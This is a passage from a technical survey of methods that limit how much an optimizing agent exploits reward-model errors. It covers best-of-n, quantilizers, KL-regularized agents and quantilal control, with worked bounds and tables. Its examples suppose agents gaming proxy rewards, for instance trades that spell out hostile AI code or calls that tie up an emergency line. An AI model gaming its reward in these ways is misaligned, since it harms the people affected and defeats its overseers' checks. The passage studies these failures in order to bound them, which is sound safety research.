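| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 (rank tilt with λ = 9) | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 0.901 | 1.32 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 |

Best-of-Poisson nearly matches the exponential tilt of uniformly distributed scores. Khalaf and colleagues find that, at the same average reward, its KL divergence exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007.

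For long texts, best-of-n can also approach the tilt by the original reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by the length, goes to zero. Their proof covers text from a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on a limited context, and rewards that add up along the text. But the number of draws has to grow exponentially with the length. At a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, a 100-token reply takes about 22,000 draws and a 500-token reply about 5 × 10²¹. The result explains why the methods are related, but it doesn't give a practical way to sample from the tilt for long replies.

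### A cap on harm is not a guarantee of quality

A cap of n limits how much the reward model's errors can grow, but only weakly. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on base outputs. The average squared error over best-of-n outputs is then at most n·δ², so the average error is at most √n·δ. With δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.5 for 100 draws and 1 for 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is useless at 400 draws because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

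Errors can grow at this rate. Suppose 1% of base outputs are worth 0 but score slightly above 0.5, while the rest are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. The root-mean-square error is then 0.05. Best-of-10 returns a worthless output 9.6% of the time. Best-of-100 does so 63% of the time, which lowers the average true reward from 0.495 under the base to 0.18.

Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on regret. Here regret is how far the average true reward falls short of that of some comparison policy. If the policy has coverage C and rewards lie between 0 and R, then for large enough n the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

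R · C · ln(R/δ) / n + √n · δ.

As n grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good output, while the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Even with the best n, the regret can be of order δ^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee regret below √C · δ/4. With δ = 0.001 and a small C, these two values are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

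Best-of-n does much better against a comparison policy whose worst-case ratio is close to its coverage. Examples are a quantilizer and a policy that always answers correctly while keeping the base's proportions among correct answers. A well-chosen n brings the regret against these policies within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit.

### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that reaches the lower limit up to a constant. It samples approximately from the optimum under the chi-squared penalty, whose density ratio is zero below a reward cutoff and linear in the reward above it. The algorithm first draws n replies and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff. It then draws a second batch, keeps each reply with probability proportional to its estimated ratio, and returns the first one it keeps. If it keeps none, it returns one extra draw from the base.

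With a penalty weight of w, the regret is at most a constant times

√C · δ + w · C + δ²/w.

This bound doesn't rise with n. About R/w draws are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, because the largest density ratio is of that order. With δ = 0.05, C = 4 and R = 1, the best penalty weight w is 0.025, so R/w is 40. Rejection sampling from an exponential tilt with the same weight could take up to e⁴⁰ draws.

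The researchers tested the algorithm with Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry exam questions (MMLU) and competition problems (MATH). They compared it with best-of-8,192, using four reward models. The table gives the lift in accuracy over the base model, in percent:

| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared | GSM8K, best-of-n | MMLU, chi-squared | MMLU, best-of-n | MATH, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-n |
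|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The algorithm did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made answers worse than the base model's. The comparison also favors the new algorithm, because the researchers chose its best penalty weight but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect the gap is small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well in that case.

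### Softening the choice

Lowering β can also limit the damage from a poor reward model. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n by three terms. One reflects the reward model's error and grows with β, because a larger β gives more weight to the largest errors. Another falls as n grows. The last is proportional to 1/β and reflects the reward lost when the tilt is weak. If the reward model is exact, ordinary best-of-n has the best bound. Otherwise, some finite β can give a better one.

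Unlike the √n bound, this one doesn't grow without limit as n increases, but it contains the square root of 1/P₀(best outputs). If the best outputs have base probability one in a million, this factor is 1,000, and an error of 0.01 becomes 10. The bound is therefore usually uninformative for free-form text.

In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered prompts from a dataset on safety vulnerabilities, and a language model's judgments served as the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the drop.

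A developer still has to choose n and β. HedgeTune, a tuning method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs true scores for a calibration sample. It converts proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer raises the average true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is the β at which true reward and proxy quantile are uncorrelated among the returned outputs.

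The method relies on a theorem that, as selection strengthens, the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The paper states this for all bounded true rewards, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average is then 0.40 for a single sample, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.99 for best-of-5,000, so it turns twice. The theorem does hold if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy quantile increases. In other cases, solving for a single turning point can find the wrong one, so a developer should look at the whole curve.

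One test used 60,000 responses to one prompt, with the relation between proxy and true reward reversed for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Another test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When true reward peaked and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was β = 0. Tuning can't account for a hidden cost because the calibration scores don't include it.

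In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use human ratings to forecast the gain from optimization before it begins. Their main tests stop at a KL divergence of 0.10. With continuous scores, best-of-2 already has a KL divergence of 0.19, so the forecast applies only to weaker selection than best-of-2.

### Noise for privacy also softens the choice

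Reward models learn from people's preferences, so a sampler's choices can reveal information about those people. *Differential privacy* limits this leak by requiring that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to every score before best-of-n selection. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly soft best-of-n, and β is one over the noise scale. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, a noise scale of 2Δ/ε gives the required privacy, so

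β = ε / (2Δ).

A strict privacy budget therefore also caps the density ratio. With Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.8 and scores between 0 and 1, β is 4 and no output becomes more than 55 times as likely, even with unlimited draws.

Noise also limits the exploitation of reward-model errors, and the paper's regret bound is lowest when the noise scale is δ/√C. If privacy requires no more noise than this, it does not worsen the bound. In the paper's example, with δ = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, this holds for any privacy budget above about 0.8.

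The theorem assumes normally distributed errors, and in this example it guarantees a regret of about 1.5, which means little unless true rewards have a wider range. With rewards up to 5 and a noise scale of 1, the rate also applies only from about 10,000 draws, where the cap from n is already loose.

Since nobody knows C in advance, Jain and colleagues also add noise to the chi-squared algorithm. In tests with two language models and four reward models, best-of-n deteriorated at large n, but neither private method did. The private chi-squared algorithm matched or beat the simpler private method, especially under strict privacy.

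### Best-of-n and tilting on the same pool

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, compares best-of-n directly with exponential tilting. The researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 preference labels from the large model, then used them to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any selection strength.

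This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting for the smallest reward model, trained on noiseless preferences. The figures for the largest were 97.2% and 97.0%.

In the paper's theoretical model, a response's true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the base is at most

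σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pD))),

where D is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. If all are relevant, raising D from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, so once n is roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons, further draws can't raise this limit.

The close agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the exact tilt is as safe as best-of-n. The researchers approximated the tilt by reweighting the 8,192 responses in each pool, and this approximation is soft best-of-n with a cap of 8,192. An output with a base probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing in such a pool, however much the exact tilt would raise its probability.

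## Agents that act over many steps

An agent that trades shares or books appointments makes many choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Steps that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. A useful bound therefore has to cover the whole *trajectory*, the full sequence of situations and actions.

### Quantilizing each step or the whole sequence

Taylor illustrates the problem with two identical games, in each of which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws each number from between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes the games jointly draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

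Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875. The base produces such a pair 1 time in 64, the joint quantilizer 1 time in 8, and the separate quantilizer every time. Expected harm is therefore 8 times the base's under joint quantilizing and 64 times the base's under separate quantilizing.

The caps on separate steps multiply, so after 100 games the separate quantilizer's cap is 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The joint quantilizer's cap is still 8, but it improves little on the base's reward. Its average reward over 100 games is about 55, compared with 50 for the base and 94 for the separate quantilizer. Raising its cap to a million increases that average only to about 64.

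Quantilizing each game separately is much safer if the games are independent and their harms add up, because each game's expected harm, and therefore the total, grows at most 8-fold. But many harms don't add up. For example, deleting a file or its backup does damage only if both are deleted. If the base distribution deletes each one 1% of the time, independently, and quantilizing separately makes each deletion ten times as likely, the chance of losing both copies rises a hundredfold.

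Assuming that harm adds up over steps can hide a disaster, even when every step looks ordinary. In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base decides by a fair coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. An agent whose trades spell out the code of a hostile AI makes each trade at most twice as likely as the base does. If harm added up over trades, expected harm could at most double. But this agent makes the disaster certain, while the disaster's probability under the base may be as low as 2^(−1,000,000). Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't produce this sequence.

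### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, extended the additive assumption to agents whose actions affect later situations. The setting is a finite *Markov decision process*: a list of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A hidden penalty of zero or more attaches to each state. The harm of a trajectory is the average of its penalties, with later steps counting for less, and the designer assumes that it averages at most k under the base policy. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.)

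Let z(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and z₀(s) the base policy's share. As in the single-step case, the worst adversary puts the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. The policy's guaranteed value is therefore

E_z[r] − k · M, where M = max z(s)/z₀(s).

Kosoy calls a policy that maximizes this value *quantilal*. Its expected harm is at most M times the base policy's, no matter how many steps it takes, because M is based on the total time each policy spends in each state, not on a product of per-step ratios.

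An agent can't divide its time among states as it likes, so a quantilal policy doesn't simply sample from a top fraction of them. If the only route to a warehouse crosses a busy road, a delivery robot has to spend time on that road. Computing the policy is still not much harder than ordinary optimization. The time shares obey linear equations, since an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The cap z(s) ≤ M · z₀(s) is also linear, so linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time if the designer knows the transition probabilities. With the usual geometric discounting, the policy can depend on the current state alone, though it generally has to randomize.

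The quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also compares states, because many routes can lead to the same corrupt state. The paper has a general version for tasks in which an agent can't keep earning high reward by staying in one state. This version samples among the states that provide high reward.

The guarantee covers only harms that can be determined from the current state. Suppose the base policy skips a safety check on 1% of days, independently, and a quantilal policy with M = 10 skips it on 10%. The chance of skipping ten given days in a row rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of ten billion. To cover harm from repeated skipping, the state has to include a record of recent skips. In the trading example, it would have to include the whole file. The bound would then hold, but there could be up to 2^(1,000,000) possible files, so a computation that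 is polynomial in the number of states would be infeasible.

### KL-regularized agents without chance

Exponential tilting also has a sequential form. A KL-regularized agent maximizes its total reward minus 1/β times the sum of its KL divergences from the base policy π₀ at each step. Its best policy tilts every choice by a score Q that includes the future:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))).

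Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. The value V(s) is the logarithm of the normalizer at s, divided by β.

Suppose that the task lasts exactly H steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and every action has only one possible outcome. Then Q(s,a) − V(s) equals the reward plus the next state's value minus the current one's. When we add these up along a trajectory, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

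density ratio = exp(β · (total reward − V(start))) ≤ exp(βH).

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) derive this identity in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. It makes the policy an exact tilt of whole trajectories. With H = 10 and β = 0.1, the cancellation keeps the cap at 2.7. Liu points out that the guarantee in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* instead multiplies the ratios of separate steps, which gives a factor of exp(βH(H + 1)), or about 60,000 for the same values.

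A policy with a high trajectory ratio isn't necessarily hard to find. Foster and colleagues show that, under extra assumptions about the model, the difficulty for a learner that explores token by token can depend on the ratio for single tokens instead of whole replies. If each of 20 tokens becomes twice as likely, the ratio is 2 for each token and about a million for the whole reply.

### The agent can't reweight luck

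The cancellation fails when actions have uncertain outcomes. An exact tilt of whole trajectories would make both good choices and good luck more likely. Suppose a free lottery ticket pays 10 with probability 1%. At β = 1, an exact tilt raises the chance of winning to 99.6%, but an agent that takes the ticket still has only a 1% chance. Liu (2026) notes in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that planning with such a tilt makes an agent seek risk. The agent would value the ticket at 5.4, although the average prize is 0.1.

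The KL-regularized agent leaves the odds alone and reweights only its own choices. The density ratio of a trajectory is then

exp(β · (total reward + total disappointment − V(start))).

The disappointment at a step is the amount by which the next state's value falls short of its average. It is negative when the agent is lucky, and it averages zero, but disappointments can add up on a particular trajectory. An agent that keeps taking good bets and losing them follows a path that its choices have made much more likely, without collecting the reward that would justify the increase in probability. Xie and colleagues believe that DPO, which relies on the exact identity, is unsuitable for stochastic environments without modification.

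A random stopping time removes the cap even if nothing else is uncertain. Liu gives the example of a single state with two actions, which pay 1 and 0 and which the base picks equally often. The task ends with probability 1/H after every step. The agent picks the paying action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is above one half, so it is (2p)^N times as likely as the base to take this action N times in a row. With H = 100 and β = 0.01, this ratio is 1.6 for 100 steps and about 147 for 1,000. No finite cap holds, because there is no limit on how many steps a task can last.

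### A power law in place of a cap

Liu proves a weaker bound that holds despite both kinds of chance. The task again ends with probability 1/H after each step, so that H is its average length, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an event has probability p under the KL-regularized optimum, its base probability p₀ satisfies

p₀ ≥ e^(−c₁βH) · p^(1 + c₂βH), with c₁ = 2.75 and c₂ = 6.

(Liu's paper uses the temperature, which is 1/β.) Solving for p gives a ceiling on what the agent can do:

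p ≤ (e^(c₁βH) · p₀)^(1/(1 + c₂βH)).

| βH | Cap on the ratio with a fixed horizon and no chance | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event, with chance | Ceiling for a one-in-a-trillion event, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 in 446,000 | 1 in 204 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 27 million |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 35 |

The ceiling has the same form as the power law for a single exponentially distributed reward. It is close to the base probability only when the tilt is very weak. At βH = 10, an event with a base probability of one in a trillion has a ceiling of 99.8%.

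The event can be any property of the whole path, including a pattern across many steps. Suppose Taylor's trader is a KL-regularized agent, H is a million minutes, and only one sequence of a million trades leads to disaster. With β = 0.01, βH is 10,000 and the probability of disaster is at most about 1 in 66,000. A power-law bound can still give protection against an event this improbable, but it gives little against ordinary rare events at the same β.

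To turn the theorem into a bound on harm, suppose that no trajectory does more than B units of damage. The average harm is the integral, over t from 0 to B, of the chance that harm exceeds t. Applying the ceiling at each t, and then Jensen's inequality, gives

E_P[c] ≤ B · (e^(c₁βH) · E₀[c]/B)^(1/(1 + c₂βH)).

With βH = 0.1 and a base average of 1 unit, expected harm is at most about 211 units if B is a million and 37,600 if B is a trillion. Unlike the quantilizer's bound, this bound requires a limit on how bad a disaster can be.

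### Why the power law holds

The proof applies the Rényi inequality from the section on light tails to whole trajectories. This reduces the problem to bounding the average of a power of the density ratio under the optimum. Liu chooses the power 1/(6βH), so that β cancels. What remains is at most the average of

exp((number of steps + total disappointment)/(6H)),

because each step's reward is at most 1 and V(start) is at least 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the number of steps from the disappointment.

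The number of steps has a geometric distribution with mean H, and the average of exp(steps/(3H)) is at most 1.5. The disappointment is harder to control because a single one can be as large as H. The expected sum of the variances is at most 2H², whereas bounding each variance separately would give about H³ over H steps. The smaller bound holds because the expected squares of successive values cancel along the path, much as the values did earlier, leaving a remainder that depends only on the rewards.

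This limit holds from every point on the path, so very large total variances are exponentially unlikely. Liu uses this to show that the average of exp(disappointment/(3H)) is at most about 1.7. Together, the two parts give an average of at most e^0.4571. Raising this to the power 6βH gives the factor e^(2.75βH) in the theorem.

Other pairs of constants also work. With c₂ = 5 and c₁ = 4.43, the ceiling for a one-in-a-million event at βH = 0.1 falls from 1 in 4,700 to about 1 in 7,400. But this proof method can't bring c₂ down to 2 or below.

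### A chain of failed calls

Liu also shows that a power of this kind is sometimes necessary, using a chain of states with two actions, "go" and "quit". Going leads half the time to a state worth H and otherwise to the next state in the chain. Quitting leads to a state worth nothing.

Suppose an agent phones clinics to find a patient an appointment. Before each call, the base policy gives up with probability 1/2, and each clinic has an appointment with probability 1/2. The eleventh number on the list is an emergency line that the agent would tie up, but the score counts it as another clinic. The agent reaches this number only if it chooses to call all ten clinics and none has an appointment. Under the base policy, this happens with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

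A KL-regularized agent with βH = 1 calls 67% of the time instead of 50%, assuming H is long enough that discounting between calls hardly matters. Each call is a sensible bet, but after every failure the agent chooses again, and each choice is tilted toward calling. If the emergency line comes after 10 failures, the agent is 19 times as likely to reach it as it would be if it called 50% of the time. The factor is about 350 for 20 failures and 2.2 million for 50. If outcomes were deterministic and the horizon fixed, the factor would be at most 2.7.

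In this chain, p₀ is about p^1.27. Liu proves that for βH up to 1, p₀ on such chains is at most p^(1 + κβH), where κ is at least 0.045. The extra power therefore has to grow in proportion to βH, but the theorem's constant of 6 may be far too large. For the emergency line after ten failures, the theorem's upper bound on the probability is about 20%, but the true probability is about 1 in 56,000.

The ratio can grow without limit only because the chain can grow longer. Quantilal control limits the share of time spent in each state. Liu proves that the ratio for this share is at most exp((2S − 1)βH), where S is the number of states the agent can reach. At βH = 0.1, this cap is 1.35 for two states and about 440 million for 100 states. A KL-regularized agent therefore has a useful cap on additive harm in a small environment, but not in a large one.

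### Choosing a whole policy at the start

In a random environment, a quantilizer can still keep every trajectory at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy if it selects a complete plan before it acts. A plan fixes a response to every situation, and the base policy's random choices amount to a distribution over plans. The quantilizer ranks these plans by average total reward and makes none of them more than 1/q times as likely as before. The environment's randomness affects each plan as it did before, so the same limit holds for trajectories.

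In the clinic example, each plan is a maximum number of calls. The two approaches compare as follows:

| Rule | Finds an appointment | Growth in the chance of reaching the line after 10 failures | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| KL-regularized, βH = 1 | 50% | 19 | 350 |
| KL-regularized, βH = 2.2 | 73% | 185 | 34,000 |
| Quantilizer over plans, q = 0.37 | 73% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

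At the same success rate, the quantilizer is far safer here. The KL-regularized agent reaches that rate with the smallest possible KL divergence, but minimizing the divergence doesn't protect the patients who need the emergency line.

The quantilizer's advantage is harder to get in practice because a developer has to estimate the average reward of whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the length of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, can train a KL-regularized agent one step at a time. A small cap on whole sequences may also leave little room for improvement in a long task, as in the 100 games.

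Carey's theory quantilizes whole policies, scored by their total reward over an episode. The trained networks instead chose one move at a time. The cap doesn't carry over to them, and small errors in imitation can compound. If each of a thousand moves on a trajectory is 1% more likely than it should be, the whole trajectory is about 21,000 times more likely. In Hopper, the network also averaged its predictions for each joint and always made the resulting movement, and there is no cap when an agent makes a fixed choice from a continuous range.

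### When the base policy is an imitation

All of these bounds compare the agent with its base policy, which is often a learned imitation of a person. The imitator may give a small probability to an action the person would never take, because it can't rule the action out. A bound relative to the imitator then permits that action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an optimizer can exploit these small probabilities even under a KL penalty.

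The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which asks a person for help when it is too uncertain about how to act. If the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, any cap on the agent's probabilities relative to the imitator's also holds relative to the person's, for single steps and whole trajectories. The paper proves that, with suitable settings, a KL penalty toward this imitator is at least as strong as one toward the person. But the theoretical version requires too much computation to be practical, and the agent may keep needing human help.
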